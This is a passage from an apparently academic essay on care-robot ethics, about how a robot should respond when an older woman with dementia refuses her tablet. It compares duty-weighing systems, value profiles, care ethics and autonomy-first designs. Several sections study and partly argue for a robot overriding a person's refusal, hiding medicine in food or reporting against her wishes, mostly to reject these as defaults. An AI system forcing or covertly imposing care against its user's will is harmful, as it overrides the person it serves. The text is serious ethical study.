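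The respondents were also the wrong people for the question. Poulsen, Burmeister and Kreps recruited them through social media, and *The Ethics of Inherent Trust in Care Robots for the Elderly* reports that 63% of the original 102 were under 50. Only 12 of those who finished were between 50 and 79, and four of them would trust the robot without understanding how it decides, compared with 16% of the younger respondents. The researchers worry that some older people may be desperate enough for care to trust whatever is on offer. They may be right, but if two of those four had answered differently, the gap would have almost disappeared.

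Two-thirds of respondents said they would need to understand how the robot makes decisions before trusting it, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it makes them. But the imagined robot runs on "computational consciousness", a program modelled on a theory of how the human mind brings information together, and Poulsen and Burmeister concede that patients probably could not examine or alter its ethical decisions. A simpler robot that showed the woman her list of values and let her reorder it would come closer to what the respondents wanted.

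*Value sensing robots* later applied the approach to loneliness among older LGBTIQ+ adults. One of the values the study identified was not receiving special attention in care, and a robot that treated more attention as better care would go against it.

### A profile of one person's values

Catrin Misselhorn also wants the robot to adapt to its user, but she starts from the Andersons' work, which she considers the most promising attempt so far. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019) criticises their reliance on ethicists. She argues that because reasonable people disagree about what a good life is, no expert is entitled to settle the question for somebody else, and decisions about care should reflect the concerns of the people they affect. She accepts that hardship can distort what people want. For example, an older woman who feels useless may think she deserves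 little help. Misselhorn would have researchers discuss such views with older people instead of letting experts overrule them.

She also thinks that autonomy, preventing harm and doing good are too few values, because they don't separate physical health from mental wellbeing and they leave out dignity, bodily integrity and the privacy of the data a robot collects. Finally, she objects that the Andersons' rule, once learned, applies to everyone in the same way.

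GenEth could accommodate much of this, since it accepts new features and could learn from the woman's own judgments. But a principle learned from one person would lack the agreement among ethicists that the Andersons require before a machine acts. Misselhorn claims that such agreement is unnecessary in a person's own home.

Her own design is a hybrid. It takes its framework from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who ask what people must be able to do and be in order to live well. Each user then decides how much the values in that framework count. Misselhorn sets out four steps:

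1. Researchers interview older people to find out which values matter to them in care, and discuss the answers with them in groups.
2. They write scenarios in which those values conflict. One asks how often, and how insistently, a robot should intervene when somebody has not moved for a while.
3. Engineers program the robot to recognise a user's pattern of choices, which she calls a moral value profile, and to act on it.
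4. Each user works through the scenarios with the robot, probably by text, and the robot builds the profile. It goes on adjusting the profile as the user rates its decisions.

Someone who fears lying on the floor unnoticed would get frequent checks. Someone who prizes being left alone would get fewer.

When a user refuses a tablet, such a profile would probably need to contain very little, judging by the Andersons' own scoring. On the MedEthEx scale, accepting the refusal is worse than calling the nurse by 0, 2 or 4 points on harm. Leaving aside medicines with a large benefit, a user could therefore choose only whether the robot should call the nurse for any harm the scale records, only for serious harm, or never. A nurse could find that out with one question, and the robot could follow the answer as a fixed rule. Training is useful only if the robot also has to handle conflicts over privacy,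 sleep, visitors and many other things, where nobody would want to answer every question in advance.

A single profile may also be too coarse. A woman might put health first when the tablet is for her heart, but privacy first in the bathroom. *Contextualised Value Model* describes a memory for conversational robots that stores how a person regards particular values and actions in a given situation. The memory is meant to help people reflect on their choices, but a care robot would need something similar.

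### The moral avatar

In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), Misselhorn develops the idea into a "moral avatar", a robot that represents or extends its user's moral character. She thinks it might protect people's autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own views. But the robot can get its user's values wrong, and its workings may be opaque, so she says the user must be able to overrule it at any time. Although taking people through the scenarios openly is cumbersome, she prefers it because a robot that inferred their values by watching them might violate their privacy.

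A user's power to overrule the robot can conflict with his own earlier instructions. Suppose a competent man tells the robot during training that he is stubborn in the mornings and wants it to insist. The next morning he refuses his tablet. If the robot accepts his refusal, his earlier instruction has no effect, but if it insists, he can no longer overrule it whenever he chooses. Misselhorn's wording suggests that the robot should follow the refusal he gives at the time, and this seems the safer reading. His profile could still determine lesser matters, such as whether the robot asks again after breakfast and whether it tells his daughter.

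In both papers, Misselhorn limits the design to physically frail people who live at home and have no cognitive impairment, which excludes the woman with moderate dementia. Training a robot early, while she could still work through the scenarios, might not solve this because, as Poulsen and Burmeister note, personality and values can change as dementia progresses. A robot using her old profile could not easily tell whether she had come to care less about her health or was having a bad morning, and she could no longer correct the profile by repeating the training.

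### Principles that only orient

Pirni and colleagues, by contrast, think care ethics can accept principles, provided these do not work as laws. They propose two, autonomy and vulnerability. They define autonomy as acting on one's own will while taking account of other people, and vulnerability as the dependence on others that everybody shares, including people in perfect health. They borrow Immanuel Kant's notion of an idea that gives thought a direction without ever being an object of knowledge, and the two principles would orient a robot in this way. Neither principle takes priority over the other, even in an extreme conflict.

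This gives some guidance about the refused tablet. If a robot may not neglect either principle, it cannot force the tablet on the woman, because that ignores her autonomy. In variant B it also cannot take the cup away and tell nobody, because that ignores her vulnerability. The responses between these two extremes remain open.

But a robot has to pick one of those rungs, and principles of equal rank don't settle which one when they conflict. If the woman still says no after the nurse has explained everything, autonomy favours leaving her alone and vulnerability favours continuing to address the problem. A person can keep both aims in mind and use judgment, but a program needs an order, a number or a further instruction. Pirni and colleagues leave translating the principles into design requirements for later work, so the principles so far guide designers better than they guide machines.

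They do suggest how a robot might learn the rest. Following David Hume and Adam Smith, they think people become moral partly because they want others to approve of them. A robot has no such wish, but engineers could program it to repeat behaviour that people approve of and change behaviour that they do not. They call this "synthetic sensitivity". A robot that had it would respond to how a person receives care, which the Andersons' robot hardly does. The danger in variant B is that the woman may approve most of a robot that stops bringing her tablets. A robot might also learn to coax her so charmingly that she never objects. To prevent either result, the engineers would again have to weigh her approval against harm.

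The philosopher Stephanie Collins, whose work Pirni and colleagues cite, sums up care ethics in a more substantive principle. *The Core of Care Ethics* (2015) claims that dependency relationships generate responsibilities. Roughly, if one person has an important unmet interest and another can meet it without great sacrifice, the second person has a responsibility to do so, though weightier considerations can override it.

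Collins's principle works well for identifying who should respond. The nurse can easily reach the woman by video within minutes, so the responsibility is hers. The robot can carry the message, but most philosophers would deny that it can hold a responsibility. The principle gives less help with what the nurse should do next, because the woman has important interests in both her health and deciding what she swallows, and she depends on the nurse for both. Other considerations can also override the responsibility, which gives it the form of one of Ross's prima facie duties, so a system that weighs duties could add it to its list. Stating care ethics as a principle therefore makes it easier to program only by making it more like the theory it was meant to replace.

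In a companion paper, *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, the same five researchers (Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues, 2021) turn principles into design requirements through a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. For the woman's robot, the value might be protecting her from harm, the norm that no refusal of a critical medicine goes unheard, and the requirement that the robot tries a second person if the nurse has not answered within five minutes. This is precise enough to build, but designers choose the norm and the five minutes before the robot starts working with her, and Poulsen and Burmeister wanted to take some of those choices away from designers.

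### Is detecting distress the same as attentiveness?

Another way to build care into a machine is to give it better senses. Misselhorn raises the possibility that emotion-recognition software could one day read a user's reaction to the training scenarios. She also describes the Utilibot, a design by Christopher Cloos. It would monitor its user's pulse, blood pressure, heart rhythm, temperature and blood oxygen, learn which changes in the home affect these readings, and choose the action with the greatest expected benefit to the user's health. It could detect the early signs of a heart attack and ask about chest pain. Cloos based the design on utilitarian theory, so this kind of sensing is not tied to care ethics.

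Tronto's four elements can each be matched with something a machine could record, but the match is incomplete.

| Moral element | What a machine could record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | A wince, a faster pulse, a cup pushed away | Signs that nobody told it to look for |
| Responsibility | Who received an alert and who answered | Whether anyone accepts the problem as theirs |
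| Competence | The right tablet at the right time | Knowing that a syrup might do instead |
| Responsiveness | Whether signs of distress fade after it acts | Whether she is content or has given up |

Attentiveness is the hardest to match because, for Tronto, it involves putting one's own goals aside. Suppose the robot can detect when the woman is tense. It could use this to stop pressing her, or to wait until she relaxes and then press her when she is least likely to resist. The detector would be equally accurate in both cases, but only the first response would resemble attention to her.

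Detection can still make a carer more attentive. If the robot's note reads "refused, seemed to wince when swallowing water", the carer has a reason to look at the woman's throat at noon. No carer was in the room at eight, so without the robot nobody would have seen the wince.

The Utilibot collects intimate data about its user, and Misselhorn points out that its design does not address privacy. Umbrello and colleagues add that the four elements of care concern carers and the people they care for, while the companies that supply the technology now mediate between them. A robot that watches for pain may be sending video of a woman in her nightdress to a firm she has never heard of. Umbrello and colleagues would therefore add values from AI guidelines, such as fairness and explicability, to those of care.

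### How well machines read pain and refusal

Pain is the best-studied signal, and most programs try to detect it from the face. These programs are usually trained on faces unlike the woman's. In 2019 Babak Taati and colleagues reported that software that locates facial features such as the eyes and mouth was less accurate on older people with dementia than on those without it. Retraining on more suitable faces helped, and newer programs may have narrowed the gap. Still, a care provider should ask whose faces a system was trained on before trusting its alerts.

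PainChek, an Australian phone app for assessing pain in people who cannot report it, divides the work between software and carer in a modest and sensible way. The app analyses a short video of the face for nine movements associated with pain. The carer then answers 33 questions about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. The software can detect facial movements a busy carer may miss, while the questions require the carer to spend time with the person and look at them. A robot alone with the woman would have to assess all 42 items itself.

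Even a fairly good detector gives many false alarms when the thing it looks for is uncommon. Suppose that the woman refuses 100 tablets over some months and that pain lies behind ten of the refusals. A detector that catches 80% of the painful refusals and wrongly flags 20% of the others would raise 26 alerts, of which eight would be right and 18 wrong. It would miss the other two painful refusals. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest using the device to add a line to a note for the carer, since a wrong alert would then lead only to an unnecessary question at noon. It would be reckless to let the robot treat the absence of an alert as proof that pain played no part in her refusal, because the MedEthEx rule would then give that refusal its full weight.

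Refusal is harder to recognise than pain because it is not a state of the body. A woman who turns her head away may be declining the cup, looking for her daughter or following a noise. Engineers train and test detectors against human judgments, which can be as unreliable as the observers' judgments of protests in the New York bathing trial. A machine trained on such labels would learn their errors, and its accuracy figure would mean little because nobody would know how often the label was wrong rather than the machine. People who knew the residents well might agree more often, and a detector could learn one person's signs from her daughter, but it would then need a new teacher for every household.

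### What language models change

In 2017 the computer ethicist whom Poulsen and Burmeister consulted thought machines' ability to deal with emotion was "definitely not up to scratch". Language models have since made that judgment out of date for speech. A robot that runs on one can recognise that a woman who says "not that again, love" is refusing her tablet, even though she never says "no" or "tablet". It can ask her what the matter is. If she answers that tablets get stuck in her throat, it can suggest more water, offer to try later, or tell the nurse that a syrup might help.

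A robot that can find new ways to phrase a request largely answers the objection that a duty-weighing robot can choose only from a short list of actions. It can also pass on a patient's reason for refusing in her own words, which helps with the objection to the single autonomy score. It helps less when a patient no longer speaks, and these patients' refusals are the hardest to interpret. The ability to rephrase also makes the robot good at wearing a patient down, because it can keep asking indefinitely, and it may even propose hiding her medicine in her yoghurt.

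Values in Motion Design suits such a robot better than the one it was written for. Designers could fix what the robot may never do, including using force, giving medicine covertly, making false statements and exceeding a set number of attempts. Within those limits, the model could choose what to say and when, to suit the woman. The limits would protect her refusal, whereas the robot in Poulsen and Burmeister's scenarios has a fixed goal that her refusal would frustrate.

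### Where the objections still hold

The table shows how well each proposal answers the five objections to duty-weighing. "Partly" means that a proposal answers the objection for some people or some kinds of refusal.

| Objection | Values in Motion Design | Misselhorn's module | Pirni and colleagues | Sensors with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers discover needs in the encounter | Partly: it updates a list of values, but the ends stay fixed | Partly: users supply the values and can revise them | Partly: it learns from reactions, but no design exists | Partly: it can ask open questions |
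| A "no" can have many causes | No: it ranks values, not reasons | No, for the same reason | Partly, through reactions | Mostly for spoken reasons, weakly for silent ones |
| Good care changes the manner of an act | Yes, for manners its designers foresaw | Partly: it adjusts how much it intrudes | No: it supplies no actions | Mostly |
| It matters who acts | No | Partly, for competent users | No | No, and feigned warmth may make it worse |
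| Care includes how the person receives it | Partly: it checks its list with her | Partly: she can rate and overrule it | Yes in aim, if approval is a good guide | Partly: it can ask her, or watch for distress |

Misselhorn finds Coeckelbergh's dismissal of people's wish for independence patronising, though she agrees that a robot must not leave people isolated. She treats the robot as the user's avatar. It acts for the user, like an alarm clock the user set the night before, and does not replace the carer. If a competent woman has asked for a reminder at eight, the reminder is in a sense her own.

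That works less well when the user objects to what the robot does. If it rings her daughter against her wishes because her profile ranks health above privacy, it is putting her earlier choices ahead of what she wants now. If she has moderate dementia, she probably did not make those choices herself. Her daughter or her nurse would have answered the scenarios for her, so the robot would be following their priorities.

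## Should a robot ever decide about a refusal?

A robot that calls the woman's daughter against her wishes has decided something about her refusal, no matter whose priorities it follows. Care ethicists have a good case that a robot misses much of what a carer does if it only compares scores. It doesn't follow that robots should never decide what happens after a refusal. A robot can decide without weighing anything, by following a nurse's rule or saying whatever its language model produces. And if nobody else is there, a response that falls short of good care may still be the best one available to the woman.

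### Three missing premises

To get from "good care is not weighing" to "robots must not decide", a care ethicist has to add something like the following:

- Robots cannot be responsive in the sense that care requires.
- Somebody must be able to answer for the response to each refusal.
- The robot can reach a human carer in time.

Followers of Noddings would readily accept the premise that robots lack the responsiveness care requires. On Tronto's account, the robot has to notice how the woman reacts to its response and adjust, which machines now do moderately well with speech and badly with silence. Either way, the premise is a reason to distrust a robot's account of why she refused, but hardly a reason to stop it from taking the cup away when she says no, because obeying a "no" takes very little understanding.

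The premise about answerability matches what some older people say. *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, reports interviews with 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine care homes in southern Finland. The interviewer read them a story in which a robot nurse, on a doctor's orders, medicates a patient by force. Two-thirds held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible, and many were adamant that the robot was not. Some thought a human nurse would be worse, because a person would know what she was doing to the patient. Many others preferred the human because they could at least ask for her reasons.

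These residents wanted somebody to question, which does not require a person to make every decision on the spot. If the robot tells the woman which nurse wrote the instruction it is following and offers to ring that nurse, she has somebody to question. So this premise counts against a robot whose response nobody has authorised, but not against one that follows a named nurse's rule.

The premise about reaching a carer is factual, and whether it holds varies by home and by hour. It holds on the woman's morning because it is part of the example. Where carers are scarce, it may be false for much of the day.

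Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a person should settle any refusal that matters when one can respond in time. This is narrower than a ban, because it leaves open what the robot should do while it waits for an answer or when nobody answers.

### Stopping and waiting are decisions too

Suppose again that a storm keeps the carer at home and cuts off the phone and the video link until night. In variant B, if the robot takes the cup away and waits for instructions, the woman it looks after will come to serious harm by evening. If a human carer knew the danger and did the same, most people would call it neglect.

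A robot cannot be negligent in the way a person can, but the people who set it up can be, depending partly on what they agreed to do. A neighbour who knows nothing about a woman's medicine does not neglect her when she goes without it. But a family that cancelled her morning visit because the robot would handle the medicine has taken on that job, and cannot defend itself by saying that the robot did nothing.

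Stopping has a similar problem when a machine is holding someone. *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025) reports that older people wanted the wearer of a robot to keep ultimate control. A 69-year-old participant said the robot should stop at once, look at what is going on, then ask whether to change what it was doing or give up. That would suit the cup and water well. But if the woman says no while a lifting robot holds her halfway between bed and chair, stopping at once leaves her hanging in the air, and lowering her means moving her after she has objected. Designers have to choose between these beforehand, and in doing so they decide how the robot responds to her refusal, even if it never reasons about it.

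The longer a robot waits, the fewer options remain. A nurse who cannot get through by video might still have time to drive over at eight in the morning, but might not by six in the evening. A robot that waits in variant B therefore needs a deadline, and somebody has to set it.

### Hand every refusal to a person

One answer is that the robot should pass every refusal on to a person. If the woman refuses the tablet it brings, someone takes over who might notice the sore throat and who can answer for what happens next. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins come closest to this view, though that is an inference from their preference for machines like Corti, which leave the decision to a human. Coeckelbergh could accept it if the woman saw the robot as the nurse's way of reaching her.

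Carers also lean this way. Londoño and colleagues surveyed healthcare workers, who rated robots that help patients into bed at 5.8 or above on a seven-point scale of ethical judgment, only about 0.2 points below robots that deliver supplies. They would let robots do the lifting and carrying with someone watching, but in their written answers they stressed that responsibility for decisions about a patient's health should always rest with caregivers. One asked who would take the blame if a robot brought the wrong drugs to the wrong room. The survey did not cover refusals.

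Family carers in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), a study of AI agents that support older adults, wanted control for a more personal reason. They felt ultimately responsible for the older person, and several wanted to make the final decision themselves, especially when it affected them. Others expected more of the agent. A 65-year-old man supporting his wife or partner thought a good agent should take part in deciding. Most of the older adults with memory impairment also wanted the agent to take an active role in decisions about their health. The people most like the woman in the example would apparently delegate more than their carers would.

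If the robot passes on every refusal, the woman in variant A cannot skip a vitamin without a nurse or a daughter knowing, and whether anyone else should know is one of the things in dispute. This answer also gives no guidance on the day of the storm, when the robot keeps ringing and the refusal stands by default.

### Autonomy as the ruling value

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) makes the most developed case against routine reporting. Sorell and Draper wrote it for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, as a companion for frail older people who live alone. They list six values that such a robot should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement (having the means to reach one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They write that when these values conflict, "autonomy, not safety, should normally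 be the ruling value in carebot design".

The argument starts from how we treat younger adults. People accept that a forgetful or clumsy man of 45 has the right to run his own life, make his own mistakes and choose company that his family dislikes. Anyone who wants to treat an older person differently must therefore show that something about being older makes her less able to decide, and weak legs are not enough. Many threats to safety are also minor. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, a robot should let her, and she should be able to switch off its reminders about the frame.

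They apply the same reasoning to medicine. A sensor that notices an untaken tablet might alert the user instead of a remote carer, leaving her free to take it or not. A robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders. If the bath overflows, it can turn off the water and ask her what to do next. Asking someone else would undermine her autonomy unless she is incapacitated.

Sorell and Draper say autonomy can give way when respecting it threatens the user's life or physical wellbeing, and that a robot may sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes. So in variant A their robot would tell the woman that her tablet is still there and do nothing more. In variant B it could probably ring the nurse.

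Applying their reasoning to her is an inference, because they were writing about people with nearly full cognitive abilities. It extends naturally to variant A, where she knows that she does not want the tablet and little depends on her taking it. It extends less well to variant B if she does not understand what the tablet is for. In that case, the comparison with a man of 45 fails for this decision, although it may still hold for what she eats, whom she sees and when she goes to bed.

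They also consider an objection care ethicists would make, that a framework built around the older person's choices is too individualistic and hides how much she depends on other people's work. On this view, her choices should perhaps count for less as the burden on her carers grows. They reply that respecting an autonomous older person need not overburden anyone, and that carers who want to know more or veto more should have to justify it. That reply is fair when the older person has a stiff hip. But if a woman's daughter would have to nurse her after a missed dose, the daughter has a justification, and the framework leaves open how much it should count.

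### What the ACCOMPANY panels said

Sorell and Draper then tested their ranking on the people it was meant for. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain. The 123 participants were older people, relatives and friends who gave care, and paid carers. They discussed four stories about older people at odds with others over a robot. In one, Marie, who has leg ulcers, ignores the robot's prompts to walk about and tells her nurse that she is moving more. In another, Louis does not want the robot to alert anyone when he falls. Participants generally looked for a compromise before deciding whose wishes should prevail, and favoured persuasion and negotiation. They often put autonomy first, except in some cases where safety was at risk.

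*What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, a separate paper by Draper, Sorell and colleagues, covers the nine groups of older people, 55 participants in all. A French participant thought the robot should accept a refusal, saying "if they say no it should be no". But the groups were uncomfortable with letting Louis program the robot never to summon help. They thought he was entitled to try to get up by himself, but not to lie there for hours while the robot stood by. They did not clearly agree on when it should step in.

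Some participants sincerely respected a refusal but still allowed attempts to change the person's mind. Some thought that a person who had accepted a robot for her health had also agreed to cooperate with it. Some accepted pressuring people, and one recommended trickery, such as pretending to press the wrong button so that a reluctant man would come across an online fishing forum.

Draper and colleagues conclude, awkwardly for care ethics, that an older adult's clear refusal should be taken at face value, as a younger adult's would be, unless there is a special reason to read it otherwise. Their project tended to treat resistance to the robot as a hidden wish for company, and had the robot or a carer respond with "let's do it together". They think this may infantilise people, since it is how adults treat a child who will not brush her teeth.

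The woman's dementia might be such a reason, but not for every refusal. The care ethicist and Draper and colleagues can both be satisfied in variant A if the robot obeys the refusal by taking the cup away at once and the carer asks about her throat at noon. The two views conflict when somebody keeps the cup in front of her while trying to find out why she refused.

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), Zhong and Schmiedel asked 23 people about a robot that would remind nursing home residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted it to encourage a reluctant resident before accepting a refusal, but the residents did not ask for this. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could tell whether a resident was wavering or had no chance of being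 persuaded. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide", and every group agreed that the resident should have the last word.

Agreement weakened as the danger grew. A caregiver in the same study thought some residents should not be allowed to walk back to their rooms alone, because they could not judge the risk. A missed therapy session resembles variant A, and a fall in an empty corridor is closer to variant B. The study included only five residents, and no one in it had lived with the robot, so the difference between residents and staff is only suggestive.

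### Never override

These findings fit an answer that gives the robot more to do. It may accept the refusal, wait, ask again, change its approach, warn her or call someone, but it may never carry out the act of care against her will. The Andersons' robots already behave like this, although the Andersons do not argue for a ban on forced care. The principles of Pirni and colleagues seem to imply one.

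The main attraction is that the robot can respond to most refusals without having to judge them correctly. If she meant a firm no in variant A and the robot comes back after breakfast, it has annoyed her, but it can apologise and go away. It also doesn't have to report every missed vitamin, which answers Sorell and Draper's worry about privacy.

The hard case is variant B on the day of the storm. The robot would ask again each hour, offer the tablet with different food, explain the danger and sound an alarm in case a neighbour hears it. If all that fails, the woman comes to serious harm that the robot might have prevented. A supporter of this answer has to accept that outcome, and can say that a human carer would often have to accept it too when a person understands the danger and still refuses. This defence is weaker if the woman does not understand the danger.

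A ban on overriding refusals has to cover hiding a refused tablet in someone's yoghurt, or the robot could easily get round it. Designers would also have to limit how often the robot asks someone to reconsider, since the ban would still allow persuasion.

### Limits agreed in advance

A third view lets a robot override a refusal, but only within limits that the person and those close to her agreed on beforehand. While her dementia was still mild, the woman might have told her nurse that if a dose was critical and nobody had answered for six hours, the robot could mix it into her food. The override would follow her own plan, and the robot would not have to judge how much her refusal counts.

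Nobody in the ACCOMPANY work proposes that prior agreement could justify giving medicine by force, so applying the idea there extends what they wrote. Sorell and Draper discuss a rehabilitation robot that pushes its user to repeat uncomfortable exercises. They suggest that whether it may do so could depend on what she agreed to when the robot came into her home. The panels also liked the idea of settling terms before a robot arrives. If a user stops cooperating, Draper and colleagues would let her withdraw and let the provider take the robot away, which is milder than force. They argue that this is not coercion if the goals were reasonable and she understood them from the start.

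That defence depends on her remembering the bargain. A woman with moderate dementia who hears that she will lose the robot unless she takes her tablets cannot connect this with a conversation two years earlier, so she hears only a threat.

Agreements to be overridden face a deeper difficulty, familiar from psychiatry, where people call them Ulysses contracts after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast. Ulysses knew he would be himself again once the song ended, but the woman will not return to the state in which she made the agreement. When she pushes the yoghurt away, the robot would be enforcing the wishes of the person she used to be, which she can no longer change. A person who never made such an agreement, or whose daughter made it for her, gets even less protection from it.

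How people come to agree to a robot also matters. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, collects warnings that whoever explains a robot to an older person has power over what she learns about it, and that relatives may press someone to have a robot in the house. If an older woman signs an agreement with an exhausted daughter and a friendly salesman beside her, it may reflect their wishes more than her own.

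Advance agreements look much better for the lower rungs of the ladder. The woman could decide how often the robot asks, which medicines it may report, and whom it should call first. She could also limit the robot, for instance by ruling out calls to her son. If she later objects, somebody can change these terms, and little is lost in the meantime.

### Weigh everything, override included

The remaining answer lets the robot compare all the actions open to it, including overriding the refusal. None of the machine ethicists discussed so far defends a robot that forces medicine on people. This hypothetical position adds override to the actions that a duty-weighing robot can choose from.

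One argument for letting a robot sometimes override a refusal is consistency. If the risk of harm can justify ringing the nurse against the woman's wishes, a larger risk might justify more. A human carer who was alone with her in the storm, and knew that she did not understand the danger, might be right to hide the tablet in her food. If a robot could do the same thing just as safely, she would be worse off with one that was not allowed to.

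Weighing autonomy against harm does not automatically lead a robot to override a refusal, as the Andersons' own rule shows. MedEthEx was never used to score force, but its scale reserves −2 for a serious violation of a duty, so override in variant B would presumably score +2 on preventing harm, +1 on doing good and −2 on autonomy. Accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous scores −2, −1 and +1 on the same duties. Accepting is therefore 4 points lower on harm, 2 lower on good and 3 higher on autonomy. The 3-point lead on autonomy satisfies the respect clause, while override satisfies no clause. With nobody to call, the rule would have the robot accept the refusal and let the harm happen.

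An ethicist who thought it wrong to accept the woman's refusal could not fix the system just by adding her case to the training set. One training case is a man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. Accepting his refusal scores 4 lower than the alternative on avoiding harm and 4 lower on doing good, but 3 higher on respecting autonomy, and it is the right answer. Accepting the woman's refusal compares at least as well with its alternative on every duty. Each clause sets only minimum differences between these scores, so any clause that covers his refusal also covers hers.

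The designers would have to change the scores, perhaps by giving a confused refusal 0 on autonomy instead of +1. The lead would then drop to 2, the harm clause would apply, and the robot would force her to take the tablet instead of leaving her alone. That outcome would depend on one point on a scale that somebody chose for a different purpose.

Errors matter most under this answer. A detector that mistakes fear for confusion would lead to a needless phone call under the other answers, but here it could lead to a struggle. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* quotes the robot ethicists Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who thought that a robot able to foresee danger might be programmed to prevent it, but warned that restraining a person to avoid harm could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". In a care home, for example, once the robot is allowed to hold a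 resident back from an icy step, the manager may want it to hold her back from the garden.

### The same morning under each answer

The table runs both variants through the four answers, first with the nurse available and then on the day of the storm.

| Answer | Variant A, nurse available | Variant A, nobody available | Variant B, nurse available | Variant B, nobody available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
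| Hand over every refusal | Nurse or carer hears about a trivial tablet | Robot keeps trying to report it, and little harm follows | Nurse takes over within minutes | Robot keeps ringing, and the refusal stands by default |
| Never override | Takes the cup away, perhaps asks once more | Same | Tries another approach, then calls | Asks, explains, sounds an alarm, and may fail |
| Agreed limits | Follows her terms, probably by accepting | Same | Calls whomever she chose | Overrides only if she agreed to it earlier |
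| Weigh everything | Accepts | Accepts | Calls | Overrides or accepts, depending on the scores |

Nearly all of the disagreement about force is in the column where the nurse is unavailable. When the nurse is available, no sensible version of any answer has the robot override the refusal in variant B. The answers still differ in variant A over whether anybody should know that the patient skipped a tablet. This matters less than forced medicine, but it will come up far more often.

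The third column also omits the risk of calling the nurse late. If the robot that never overrides spends the morning trying new approaches, she may have no time left to visit. For a critical medicine, it would be better to call her early and keep trying while she is on her way.

### What justifies treating yielding and overriding differently?

Most people intuitively feel that a robot may give way to a patient but should not use force. To test this, Laakasuo and colleagues first had 135 visitors to a Finnish library read a story in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate an unwilling patient. Readers judged the human and robot alike when the nurse gave way, but rated the robot about one point lower than the human on a seven-point scale when the nurse used force.

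The pattern survived three larger experiments. It changed little with whether the story described the nurse as competent, whether the patient later died of an unrelated cause, or whether the doctor giving the orders was a human or an AI. But the nurse in the story had information that the medicine was not absolutely necessary, which puts the story closer to variant A than to variant B. Laakasuo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people's tolerance of a robot's interference varied with the severity of the illness. And the fact that many people share a reaction does not by itself justify it.

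One traditional justification for yielding to a refusal is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A robot that forces a tablet on a patient acts on her body, while a robot that yields only lets her illness take its course. This reasoning works for a bystander but poorly for a robot that has replaced the person who used to make sure she took her medicine, because failing at a job one has accepted is more than letting something happen.

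A better justification is that yielding usually leaves time for someone to put things right. Let H be the harm of the missed dose, F the harm of forcing her, including fright, injury and lost trust, and q the chance that someone gets to her in time after a call. If the robot yields and calls, the expected harm is (1 − q)H. Even if override always worked, it would come out ahead only when

(1 − q)H > F

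If a nurse answers 95% of calls, weighing favors overriding a refusal only when missing the dose would be more than 20 times as bad as forcing it. With nobody to call, missing the dose would only have to be worse than forcing it. So even someone who accepts weighing has a strong reason to forbid override wherever people answer the phone. A care ethicist may deny that force and a missed dose can be weighed on the same scale, and would then reach the ban more quickly.

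The formula does not support a robot that yields and tells nobody. Without a call, q falls almost to zero and she bears the whole risk. Yielding deserves special treatment when the stakes are high and the robot also calls someone. A designer who cites her autonomy to justify a silent robot in variant B, when she does not understand the danger, is using it to excuse neglect.

The Finnish residents saw the robot as a cold machine that nobody could negotiate with, which suggests another reason that does not depend on outcomes. Someone who uses force on a person owes her an explanation at the time, and should be willing to stop if the explanation turns out to be bad. Language models weaken the residents' complaint, since a robot can now give its reasons and listen to the person's. But if the robot is following a rule that it cannot set aside, her arguments make no difference.

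These reasons support a firm default against override, but they do not prove that override could never be right. They are weakest when a confused person is in grave danger and nobody can reach them. Even then, the best argument for a ban may be that designers cannot make an exception for such emergencies without putting a machine that can use force in the home every day.

### Judging people and robots together

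However this question is answered, the result depends on whether somebody responds when the robot calls. Li argues that robot ethics has looked too narrowly at one person and one machine. The human-robot-system interaction model, which Li developed with van Wynsberghe, places the robot between the person receiving care and a network of nurses, doctors, relatives and friends. On this view, the robot gives the person a new route to the network's care rather than providing care itself, and ethicists should judge how the network changes when the robot arrives, including who takes over which tasks and who becomes responsible for what.

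Two identical robots that follow the same rule can then deserve opposite verdicts if one is in a home whose agency staffs its phone line all day and the other is in a home where calls go to voicemail after nine. Whoever left the line unstaffed made the decision that matters in variant B, probably months before the woman refused anything.

Li's model also shows that a robot handing a refusal over to a remote nurse doesn't fully replace having a nurse in the room. A paediatrician who suspects child abuse can look further and ask more questions, while a machine passes on only what it can record. A nurse who sees the woman through the robot's camera may miss the untouched breakfast behind it. Because the robot usually remains tied to its manufacturer, the woman may also be trusting that company when she trusts her nurse with a refusal.

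Judging the whole system risks spreading responsibility until nobody has it. One of Londoño and colleagues' participants wondered whether the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer would be responsible if a robot malfunctioned while moving a patient. An agency can prevent some of this by naming, for each critical medicine, one person who must respond and a backup in case that person does not.

The wider view also brings out a kind of refusal that none of the four answers was designed for, in which the patient objects to the robot rather than the care. Li describes a patient who does not want a robot to lift him. His hospital has already chosen robots for efficiency, and his nurse has to carry out that choice. The woman, too, may want her tablet but push the cup away because a machine is holding it. The robot can respect that by leaving the room, but then somebody else has to bring the tablet.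 If her family or the agency has not kept anyone who can, she can refuse the robot only by going without her medicine.
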